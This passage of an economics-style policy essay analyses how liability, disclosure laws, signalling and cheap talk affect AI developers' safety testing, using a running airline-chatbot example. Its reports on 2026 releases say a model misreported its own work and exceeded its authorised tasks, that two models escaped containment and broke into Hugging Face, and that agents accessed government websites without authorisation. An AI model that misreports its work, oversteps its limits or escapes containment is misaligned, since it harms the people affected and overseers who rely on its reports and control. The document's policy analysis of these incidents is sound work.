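| Share of firms that test, mandatory / voluntary | 50% / 50% | 0% / 50% |
| Social welfare, mandatory / voluntary | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.150 / 0.163 |

When harm is usually low, the same firms test whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Mandatory disclosure is better in this case because it stops most buyers from buying products whose harm to them exceeds the products' value. When harm is usually high, mandatory disclosure lowers the value of testing to just below its cost of 0.2, so nobody tests. Under voluntary disclosure, half of the firms test, and those with good results publish them and sell to everyone.

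Hiding bad news does no harm in the second example, because most buyers already avoid products they know nothing about. Similarly, deployers with a prior of 0.4 mitigate when a developer is silent, so disclosing the warning would not have changed what they do. At a prior of 0.1, deployers trust silent developers, so hiding a warning leaves them unprotected.

These examples are a weak argument against disclosure laws for AI. Voluntary disclosure does better in the second by only 0.013, and only because the cost of a test lies between 0.175 and 0.218. Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better. Developers also run many safety tests for their own purposes, such as finding faults they can fix before release. A duty to publish the results would discourage few of these tests. It is most likely to discourage tests that a developer can easily do without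 and that could reveal a problem that would be expensive for the developer.

A government could avoid the problem by making both testing and disclosure compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if regulators could control testing perfectly, but note that regulators know too little to do so. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

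An AI developer could exploit a loose rule in the same way. At the prior of 0.1, it could choose a test that flags 90% of hazardous models and 45% of benign ones. A warning would raise deployers' belief that the model is hazardous to only 0.18, so none of them would mitigate. The developer would lose no sales, even though it obeyed a law that required it to test and publish. A testing duty therefore has to limit both error rates or assign the choice of test to someone else.

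### Liability and the deployer's own precautions

Liability can give developers a reason to test without prescribing how they do it. Polinsky and Shavell compare two common liability rules. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms therefore take enough care to avoid liability, and consumers bear any remaining losses. Information about those losses matters to consumers as much as it would without liability, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure compare in the same way.

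Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. If consumers can do nothing to reduce the harm, they no longer care how risky a product is, because they know the firm will compensate them. Making disclosure mandatory then has no effect. The firm's knowledge still affects what people buy, because the firm charges more for products it expects to cause more harm.

AI deployers can reduce the harm, though, and full compensation removes their incentive to do so. If the developer must pay for every wrong answer about refunds, the airline won't spend 20 on human review to prevent a loss of 100, even after a warning that its chatbot is hazardous. The expected total cost is therefore 10 whether or not the developer tests.

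Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem in their closing remarks. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which frees the firm from liability if the consumer failed to take reasonable precautions. They argue that firms would want to disclose even bad news under this defence. The firm pays for any harm that careful consumers suffer, and it loses sales when consumers have to spend money on precautions. It therefore wants consumers to know the true risk and take the right precautions.

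This motive can be strong. In the running example, suppose courts expect deployers to mitigate whenever they know that the probability of a hazard is above 0.2. A developer that hides a known hazard must pay 100. If it discloses the hazard before the sale, the deployer spends 20 on mitigation and pays 20 less for the model, so disclosing saves the developer 80.

The developer also has a reason to test. It expects to pay 10 in compensation without a test, but to lose only 0.1 × 20 = 2 in lower prices with a perfect one. The test is therefore worth 8 to the developer, the same as it was worth to the deployer when the deployer bore the losses. The developer no longer prefers to go without a test, and the government doesn't need to impose a separate duty to disclose.

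This depends on courts judging precautions well. A developer might attach the same warning to every model and then argue that any deployer without human review was careless. Such a warning carries no information, so the deployer's belief is still 0.1 and mitigation isn't worth its cost. If a court accepted the argument, the developer would escape liability without testing anything. The defence should apply only if the warning was specific enough to justify the cost of acting on it.

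### Developers that cannot pay for the damage

Liability is weaker when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose the developer in the last example can pay at most 50, and the price of an untested model stays the same. A perfect test is now worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the developer, not 8. If it can pay at most 15, the test is worth nothing, because hiding a known hazard costs it 15, less than the 20 it would lose in lower prices by disclosing it.

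Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study how to make such firms test more. They begin with a case in which a California court in 2019 ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint sold before the 1978 ban, essentially because the company knew or should have known about the danger. The words "should have known" matter because firms that were liable only for dangers they knew of would have a reason not to test.

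In the model, a firm gathers noisy evidence over time about whether its product is dangerous, and pays for as long as it continues. It launches the product once the evidence of safety is strong enough, and abandons it once the evidence of danger is strong enough. If a launched product causes damage, the firm pays a penalty capped below the amount of the damage. The regulator can't punish a firm for launching recklessly if the product causes no damage.

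Suppose launching a model is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society, a hazard causes damage of 100, and the developer can pay at most 20 of that. If no more evidence is available, society is better off without the model when the probability of a hazard is above 0.2, but the developer prefers to launch it at any probability up to 0.5.

Poggi and Strulovici prove that even under the highest possible penalty, the firm tests too little and always launches on weaker evidence of safety than it should. This holds when the maximum penalty is smaller relative to the firm's profit than the damage is relative to society's benefit. In the example, these ratios are 2 and 5. The result can hold even when society gains more from the launch than the firm does.

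The regulator can't raise the penalty above the cap, but it can lower the penalty for firms that tested thoroughly. A developer in the example might owe 20 after an accident if it had weak evidence of safety, and 10 if it had strong evidence. It would have a reason to keep testing until it qualified for the lower penalty. Poggi and Strulovici show that such penalties can make firms meet any stricter standard of evidence, as long as the standard is higher for firms with more reason to suspect a danger.

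The regulator doesn't need to ask firms what they initially suspected, because a firm that suspects a danger has more to gain from testing. More evidence lowers the penalty, and the penalty matters only if the product is dangerous. This approach fails if the regulator also charges firms that cause no damage, because a firm with a dangerous product may then launch on weaker evidence than a firm with a safe one.

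The model leaves out deployers. In it, the firm either launches the product or abandons it, and nobody can take precautions afterward. For AI, lower penalties for developers that test thoroughly would make them better informed but would not by itself make them tell anyone what they found. Courts would also need reliable records of what a developer had tested before the accident. Requiring developers to publish their tests in advance would make it harder for them to invent tests later.

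### What current rules require

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what AI developers disclose and left them to choose their own tests. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires certain developers of the largest models to publish how they manage risks, disclose more about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report some safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Every developer of such models must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

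New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

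Neither law specifies which test developers must run or how precise it must be. The RAISE Act's text, published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that skips a test it promised breaks the law, so its promise is more binding than a voluntary threshold. But this duty doesn't prevent a developer from promising a weak test.

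According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers can also redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they justify the redactions and keep records.

The penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expected to lose more than the fine by publishing a bad result would need another reason to obey, such as its reputation or the risk of lawsuits.

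A disclosure duty also works only if the state can find out what a developer knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can, by issuing subpoenas and requiring sworn testimony. SB 53 helps by protecting whistleblowers who report serious risks.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on testing by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations to companies planning to build them into their own AI systems. An airline that builds its own chatbot on such a model could therefore receive this information directly. But the Act's original list of minimum contents for the documentation doesn't include safety test results.

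Detailed risk information goes to regulators instead. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that model reports under the Code, which regulators receive privately, must describe how a developer uses a model, including to develop and evaluate other models.

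The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is about checking rather than disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

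The Accord creates no legal duties. It doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditors also have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Disclosure | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Developer chooses the method | Framework, release reports, incidents | The public and the state |
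| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developer chooses the method | Framework, release reports, incidents | The public and the state |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Required for models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, model reports | Companies that build on the model; regulators |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | External auditor checks internal controls | None promised outside the company | A committee of the company's board |

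The Accord avoids the problem of strategic ignorance. A finding that stays inside the company doesn't reduce its sales, so the company has little reason to avoid testing, and it can fix the faults the auditor finds. But deployers get no help deciding whether to pay for protection against the faults that remain.

The two state laws, by contrast, make information public but let developers choose tests that are unlikely to find anything. Developers' reports under these laws also focus on catastrophic risks, so the airline would learn little from them about wrong answers on refunds.

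Other states and later laws try to fill the gap with outside testing. The Paypers reports that Illinois's similar law, SB 315, adds independent audits from the start of 2027. New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. In September 2026, California passed two more laws that create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

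*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends this combination of disclosure rules and outside evaluation, along with legal protection for the evaluators. Outside testing informs deployers even when the developer prefers not to know. It also gives the developer less reason to avoid testing. If outsiders would find and publish half of the hazards anyway, then at the prior of 0.1 testing costs the developer only 0.05r, half as much as before. A modest benefit from finding a fault early could then be enough to make the developer test.

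### Whether reports should be due at release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new model. One objection is that developers are already in a hurry at that point, so staff will rush a report that is holding up a release, even if that makes it worse. A deadline at release can also lead people to assume that a model is harmless until outsiders can use it, although the developer's own staff may have used it for months.

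Charnock and colleagues list theft, sabotage and models that pursue unintended goals among the risks of internal use. A report at release comes too late for these risks. Requiring a report before internal use would make the rush worse, and companies would resist revealing models they hadn't announced.

Regular reports, such as every three months, would avoid the rush. A developer would then often rely on an earlier model's results as evidence about a newer one. This is reasonable if models improve slowly and safeguards have some margin, but it gets riskier as progress speeds up.

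Deployers lose something when a report comes late, because they have to decide about mitigation as soon as they start using a model. Suppose they use it for a year, and losses and mitigation costs build up evenly. With a rushed 90%/10% test that is ready at release, their expected cost is 4.6. With a perfect test that arrives three months late, it is 2.5 while they wait and 1.5 afterward, a total of 4, so the late test is better. But if the developer replaces the model after six months, and the same losses and costs fall within that time, deployers wait for half of the model's life. The expected cost with the late test then rises to 6, and the rushed test is better.

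A deadline at release also gives developers a strong reason to test. If a developer can't sell a model until it has published a result, it earns nothing from the model without testing. A quarterly schedule puts much less pressure on developers. But a release deadline also makes developers want the quickest test that the law will accept, so minimum standards for precision become more important.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. A developer could publish its main results and their error rates at release, and a fuller report a month or a quarter later. California and New York already have a similar rule for internal use, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes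 first. The public would get a high-level summary, and only regulators and trusted third parties would see sensitive details.

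## Showing safety through costly actions

A developer can also persuade deployers that its model is safe without showing them evidence. For example, it could promise to compensate every deployer its model harms. A developer that knew its model was hazardous would expect to pay often, so deployers can infer that a developer willing to make the promise probably has a benign model. Economists call this signalling. Deployers only need to see what the developer did and know that it would have been too expensive for an unsafe developer, whereas disclosure requires them to check the evidence.

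*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard example. Half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart before hiring them. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the others only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they don't get the education. More productive workers do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same raise. Employers therefore find that education predicts productivity, as they expected.

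### When a signal separates safe from unsafe

Let r be what a developer gains when deployers don't mitigate. If deployers trust only developers that take a certain action, it separates the two kinds of developer when

- it costs a developer with a benign model no more than r, and
- it costs a developer with a hazardous model at least r.

The result is called a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of developer do the same thing, so deployers learn nothing. Spence describes one in which nobody studies, and another in which everyone gets the same qualification because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive. AI developers could likewise all end up paying for a safety certificate that is as easy to get for a hazardous model as for a safe one.

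Even a signal that works can be wasteful. If employers in Spence's example knew nothing about individual workers, they would pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the others keep 1.25 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. Signalling is more useful in AI because deployers can use the information to pay for mitigation only where the model is hazardous.

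### A promise to pay for harm

Suppose that, in the running example, r = 5, a hazardous model always harms an unprotected deployer, and a benign model never does. The developer knows which kind it has and can promise to pay a deployer W after any harm. If deployers trust this promise, a developer with a hazardous model gains 5 by making it but later pays W, so it has no reason to make the promise if W is at least 5. A developer with a benign model never has to pay, so the promise costs it nothing. Deployers then mitigate only the hazardous models, at an average cost of 2, the same as with a perfect test.

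Deployers can't always prove that a model caused their loss. If they can trace only one harm in ten to the model, a developer with a hazardous model expects to pay W/10, so W must be at least 50 to deter the developer from promising to pay. Courts may also blame benign models by mistake. If a developer with a benign model has to pay 2% of the time, the promise is worth making only if W is at most 250. If courts blamed benign models as often as hazardous ones, no value of W would deter only the developers with hazardous models.

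Courts may not enforce very large promises. Daughety and Reinganum point out in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* that courts don't enforce agreed damages above the expected harm. A hazardous model costs the deployer 100, so if courts enforced nothing above that, deployers would have to trace at least one harm in twenty for the promise to work.

The promise also fails if the developer can't pay. Suppose 100 deployers use the model, so the developer gains 500 if none of them mitigate. With W = 50 and one harm in ten traced, a hazardous model leads to ten claims, or 500 in total. A developer with only 300 loses at most 300, so it gains 200 by making a promise it can't keep. Raising W doesn't help, because the developer still can't lose more than it has. Insurance could cover the claims, but developers with hazardous models would buy it too unless the insurer could recognise them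 and charge them more.

As with testing, developers have little reason to make such a promise at a prior of 0.1, because deployers don't mitigate anyway. At a prior of 0.4, a developer with a benign model can persuade deployers not to mitigate by making a promise that would cost a developer with a hazardous model more than 5.

Like strict liability, a generous indemnity can make deployers careless. Suppose that even a benign chatbot has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 if the airline doesn't keep its refund rules up to date, and that updating them costs 1. Without an indemnity, the airline spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 2. If the developer covers 60 of any loss, the airline's own expected loss is only 0.8, so it stops updating the rules. The developer then pays 1.2 on average for losses that the airline could have prevented for 1.

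*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) studies why warranties cover only part of a loss, using a model in which buyers and sellers both affect how well a product works. A small indemnity is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard* (Lutz, 1989) shows that when buyers choose how well to maintain a product, a seller can signal high quality with low warranty coverage and a low price.

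### Prices as signals

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, a firm knows whether its product is safe, but buyers see only the price. The firm can also pay an independent party to verify the product's safety. A safe firm signals with a high or a low price depending on whether a safe or an unsafe product costs more to supply, including expected liability payments.

If the firm bears little liability, the safe version usually costs it more to supply. The safe firm then charges more than it would if buyers could see how safe the product was. A high price loses sales, which hurts an unsafe firm more because it makes more profit on each unit. If the firm bears most of the liability, the unsafe version costs more to supply, and the safe firm signals with a low price. An unsafe firm would make too little on each unit to gain by copying that price.

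For example, suppose buyers would pay up to 12 for the first unit of a safe product and 10 for the first unit of an unsafe one, and each price increase of 1 reduces the firm's sales by one unit. The unsafe version costs the firm 2 per unit. The table compares a safe version that costs 3 per unit with one that costs 1.

| | Safe version costs 3 | Safe version costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm's price if buyers can see safety | 7.5 | 6.5 |
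| Safe firm's price if it must signal | 10 | 4 |
| Safe firm's profit if buyers can see safety / if it must signal | 20.25 / 14 | 30.25 / 24 |
| Total gain to buyers and safe firm if buyers can see safety / if it must signal | 30.4 / 16 | 45.4 / 56 |

An unsafe firm charges 6 and earns 16 in both cases. It would gain nothing by copying the price of 10 or the price of 4, because it would still earn 16. At 10 it would sell two units at a profit of 8 each, and at 4 it would sell eight units at a profit of 2 each.

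The safe firm will pay up to 6.25 for verification whether the safe version costs 3 or 1, because its profit rises by that much when it no longer has to signal. When the safe version costs 3, verification is worth 14.4 to buyers and the firm together. If verification costs between 6.25 and 14.4, the firm keeps charging the high price, even though buyers and the firm together would be better off with disclosure. When the safe version costs 1, even free disclosure makes buyers worse off, because the firm no longer needs to keep its price low.

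Daughety and Reinganum therefore find that compulsory disclosure can help only when the safe version costs more. Requiring disclosure can also give firms a reason to make safer products. In the example, the safe firm earns 4.25 more than the unsafe one if both must pay for verification, but it earns less if verification is voluntary and costs more than 4.25.

Naive buyers affect whether the firm signals safety or discloses it. Disclosure becomes less common if they assume the product is safe and more common if they assume it is unsafe. Suppose one buyer in ten assumes the product is safe unless the firm discloses otherwise. When the safe version costs 3, the unsafe firm then earns 16.8 without copying the safe firm. This gives it less reason to imitate, so the safe firm can lower its price a little, and disclosure is worth only 5.6 to the safe firm. If one buyer in ten instead assumes the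 product is unsafe, disclosure is worth about 6.3, slightly more than before.

Prices are probably a weak signal of an AI model's safety. The firm in this economic model has no competitors and its product varies only in safety, so buyers know why the price is high. But an AI model may be expensive because it is more capable, needs more computing power or has few rivals.

### Delaying or cancelling a release

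On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the model was also better at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers might have wanted.

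The cancellation was bad news about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could be good news about OpenAI's other models if it shows that the company holds back models that fail its tests. However, a careless developer might have done the same, because OpenAI may have given up little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models the week before and said that others would follow soon. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

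OpenAI was also under pressure. In July, two of its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development.

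OpenAI may also have had a simpler commercial reason, since a model that misreports its own work is a poor product. Zvi reports that Sam Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. But OpenAI announced the decision just before its annual developer conference, where it usually launches new models, so it did give up some publicity.

Suppose deployers think OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless. If a careful developer would cancel such a model 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, the cancellation raises the probability that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 67%. If a careless developer would have cancelled 70% of the time because it was under pressure and had little to lose, the probability rises only to 53%. The second estimate seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI had many other reasons to cancel.

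A delay can be an even worse signal, because it may cost an unsafe developer less than a safe one. Suppose releasing a model now instead of later would earn its developer an extra 10, but an unsafe model would also cost its developer 4 in accidents during that time. Delaying then costs the safe developer 10 and the unsafe one 6, since the unsafe one also avoids the accidents.

The delay can work as a signal if someone tests the model in the meantime. Suppose an outside evaluator runs the 90%/10% test, and company policy requires deployers to mitigate after any warning. A benign model passes 90% of the time, so its developer expects to gain 4.5 from the test, while the developer of a hazardous model expects to gain 0.5. A delay that costs each of them between 0.5 and 4.5 is worthwhile only for the developer of the benign model.

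Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that caution is especially expensive when the first company to release a technology gains a lasting advantage. They add that later companies sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. In that case, delaying a release costs a company little, so the delay is a weak signal of safety.

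OpenAI had also slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, and did so in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it used the delay to introduce isolated test environments and broader monitoring. These changes may have made the model safer, but a developer that needed better security would have had reason to delay even if no one else would know about it.

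### Accepting liability

Of the signals available to AI developers, accepting liability comes closest to meeting both conditions, because what a developer pays depends directly on how much harm its model does. It suits the airline's problem well because a record of the conversation can show what the chatbot told a customer, and each loss is small enough for a large developer to pay.

A developer might offer to pay for reasons other than confidence that its model is safe. It may be so rich that the claims hardly matter, or its lawyers may expect to defeat most of them. It may also exclude the hazards that worry it most. Deployers should look at what the promise excludes, and at whether the developer would lose more than it gains if the model turned out to be hazardous.

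A developer's promise to pay for damage can't show that a disaster is unlikely, because the developer couldn't pay for a disaster. Zvi is willing to accept some damage from OpenAI's experiments if OpenAI can pay for it and does, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

### Publishing bad news

A developer can also try to show that it is honest by publishing unfavourable findings. But if admitting a small fault costs any developer 1 in lost sales and earns it trust worth 5, a developer hiding a serious fault will admit the small one too. The admission distinguishes honest developers from dishonest ones only if it helps outsiders find the serious fault. If outsiders find it with probability q and then stop trusting the developer, the dishonest developer gains 5(1 − q) − 1 from the admission, which is negative only when q is above 80%. Publishing enough detail for others to repeat the tests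 is therefore a much better signal than admitting a few faults.

Disclosing bad news also costs a company less when nobody can buy the model. OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so its findings about the model couldn't reduce sales. Anthropic took more of a risk when it reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers than its predecessor, because an airline choosing a chatbot might pick a different model as a result. But the same report contained better news about most kinds of misleading behaviour, so the disclosure is only modest evidence of candour.

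Developers may publish bad news because they have to, or because it would come out anyway. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed several others, including some in which its agents accessed government websites without authorisation. The owners of those sites might have discovered this themselves. California also requires large developers to report some safety incidents, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit that law and the EU's code. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to Anews. Deployers learn more about a developer's honesty from bad news it publishes early and voluntarily.

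### Can developers signal what they don't know?

Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argues that better signals are urgently needed. Companies and governments that distrust their rivals will cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. If they could see that their rivals were being careful, they could be careful too without falling behind.

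Brundage wants outsiders to be highly confident that a developer won't cause catastrophic harm and that its statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate. Many of the proposals involve checking evidence. For example, neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing all the supporting information, and rivals could share information gradually as trust grew. Brundage cites inspections of nuclear weapons facilities and chemical factories as evidence that even adversaries can check each other's claims while protecting some secrets.

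Brundage acknowledges that showing safety through costly actions will be difficult for AI, because the same system can have harmless and harmful uses, and the evidence may expose trade secrets or weaken security. A convincing signal may also require developers to give up more freedom than they are willing to.

A more serious objection is that developers often don't know whether their models are safe, and an indemnity shows only what the developer believes. In the running example, a developer that has never tested its model expects to pay 0.1 × W if deployers can trace every harm. It will therefore promise any amount up to 50, even though one in ten such models is hazardous. Promises between 5 and 50 keep out only developers that know their model is hazardous.

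A promise to pay more than 50 would give developers a reason to test first. A perfect test would then be worth 4.5 to a developer, because nine times out of ten the developer could safely make the promise and gain 5. But if deployers can trace only one harm in ten, the promised payment has to be above 500, which is five times the deployer's loss, and courts might not enforce a promise that large. If deployers can trace every harm, a promise to pay more than 50 would also stop the airline in the earlier example from updating its refund rules.

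This ignorance is a problem at the leading labs, which can't credibly signal that a model is safe if they don't know whether it is. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said that it might find more incidents. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI said that it can't yet rely fully on its models' alignment to prevent harm during research.

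The objection is weaker for claims about the developer's own conduct. A developer knows whether it ran other tests, left out a bad result or gave auditors a different model from the one it sells. Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers around the world to report false claims of this kind. If a lie is worth 5 to a developer and insiders expose one lie in ten, the penalty must be at least 50 to deter it. If a reward leads them to expose half, a penalty of 10 is enough, which even a developer with little money could pay.

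## Whether warnings are believed and acted on

A developer that publishes no evidence and offers no indemnity can still tell deployers that its model is safe. Nobody can check this kind of claim, which game theorists call cheap talk, so deployers learn nothing from it if the developer never wants them to mitigate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out when a listener can learn from cheap talk.

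### When cheap talk is informative

Deployers can learn more if the developer bears part of the harm. In an earlier example, mitigation costs the developer 5 in revenue and an unmitigated hazard costs it 10. With these costs, a developer that knows for certain whether its model is hazardous wants the same thing as deployers, so it has no reason to lie and deployers can believe it without seeing evidence.

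A developer with an imperfect test is harder to believe. The developer wants mitigation only if the probability of a hazard is above 0.5, while deployers want it above 0.2. At a prior of 0.1, a warning from the 90%/10% test raises the probability to 0.5, so the developer is just willing to pass it on. If the test flagged 20% of benign models instead of 10%, a warning would raise the probability only to one third. Deployers would want to hear about it, but the developer would call the model safe. A more precise test can therefore make a developer more honest as well as better informed.

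The same conflict arises when hazards vary in size. In the earlier example with severities from 0 to 100, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm could commit to saying "no action needed" for severities up to 40. Without commitment, it would say so up to 50, because it wants mitigation only above that level, and deployers would mitigate regardless of what it said. If it bears at least 12.5% of the harm, it wants mitigation for every severity above 40, so deployers can believe it whether or not it has committed.

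Crawford and Sobel also considered listeners who can choose how strongly to respond. Suppose deployers match their protection to the severity they expect, and the developer wants them to act as if it were a fixed number of points lower. Suppose also that each side's loss rises with the square of the distance between the chosen protection and the level that side prefers. The developer can then credibly say only which of a few ranges the severity falls in.

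| Gap between developer and deployer | Most ranges the developer can credibly distinguish | Where the ranges divide |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 1 (no information) | – |
| 10 points | 2 | 70 |
| 5 points | 3 | 53 and 87 |
| 1 point | 7 | Six points between 26 and 98 |

With a gap of 10, a developer whose model has a severity of exactly 70 wants deployers to act as if the severity were 60. Deployers expect a severity of 35 if the developer says "low" and 85 if it says "high". Both are 25 points from 60, so the developer is indifferent, and developers whose models are above or below 70 prefer to tell the truth. The lowest range is always the widest, so a "low" rating from such a developer is much vaguer than a "high" one.

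These are the best outcomes deployers can hope for. If deployers expect the developer's statements to be uninformative, they will ignore all of them, and the developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully.

### A reputation for honesty

A developer that releases many models has another reason to tell the truth. Suppose again that the prior is 0.4 and the developer gains 5 whenever deployers don't mitigate. If deployers believe the developer, they leave 60% of its models unmitigated, and it gains an average of 3 per release. If they don't believe it, they always mitigate and it gains nothing.

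Lying about a hazardous model earns the developer 5 now, but if deployers find out, the developer loses 3 on each later release. If deployers always find out, honesty is better for a developer that expects at least two more releases. If they find out only one time in ten, honesty is better only if the developer expects at least 17 more. Honesty also depends on deployers not knowing which release will be the last, because the developer would lie about that one.

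A developer that faithfully reports the results of the 90%/10% test will still call a hazardous model safe in 4% of releases. Deployers who can't tell such a mistake from a lie must either forgive some lies or punish some honest developers. A more precise test reduces the number of these mistakes.

In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) study a platform that gives a customer probability forecasts and incurs a penalty when they differ from the truth. If the penalty is small, the customer responds less to the forecasts. If it is large, the platform can do as well as if it had committed to a reporting rule in advance. A developer's reputation can therefore replace commitment, but only if the developer has enough to lose by being wrong.

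### A reputation for accuracy

Deployers may also doubt whether an honest developer knows what it is talking about. Suppose they can't tell whether a developer has the 90%/10% test or a worthless one that flags 18% of models at random. Call the probability that it has the good test its reputation. With a prior of 0.1, a warning raises the deployer's belief that the model is hazardous to

0.1 + 0.4 × reputation.

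Deployers mitigate only if this is above 0.2, so they ignore warnings from a developer whose reputation is below 25%. The outcome after each report changes the developer's reputation, provided deployers eventually learn whether the model was hazardous.

| Reputation before | After a correct warning | After a false alarm | After a missed hazard | After a correct clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
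| 5% | 21% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 68% | 19% | 5% | 32% |
| 90% | 98% | 83% | 52% | 91% |

A developer with a reputation of 30% can still persuade deployers to mitigate, but after one false alarm they will ignore its next warning. Suppose it privately puts the probability of a hazard at 30%, which is high enough to make mitigation worthwhile. If it issues a warning, it has a 70% chance of raising a false alarm and losing its influence. If it stays silent, it loses its influence only if the hazard is real, a 30% chance. A developer that wants deployers to heed its next warning may therefore stay silent about a risk they should act on.

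When a developer's reputation is 90%, a false alarm lowers it by 7 points and a missed hazard lowers it by 38, so the developer is tempted to warn too often.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, solve a full model of this trade-off. Their example is the World Health Organization, which receives early information about possible pandemics and wants countries to prepare. In the model, an agency faces a series of threats and decides each time what to tell a stakeholder that has no information of its own but remembers how earlier warnings turned out. The agency wants the stakeholder to respond properly to the current threat, but also to listen to future warnings.

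They find that only an agency with a moderate reputation always tells the truth. An agency with a low reputation downplays threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. An agency with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates threats, and does so more as its reputation gets worse. It exaggerates to protect its reputation, which is not why a developer that sells monitoring services over-warns.

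*Optimal Credible Warnings* (Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about agencies that people distrust. In its model of flood warnings, people revise their opinion of the warnings after each false alert or missed flood, and low credibility leads the official in charge to warn at lower probabilities of flooding.

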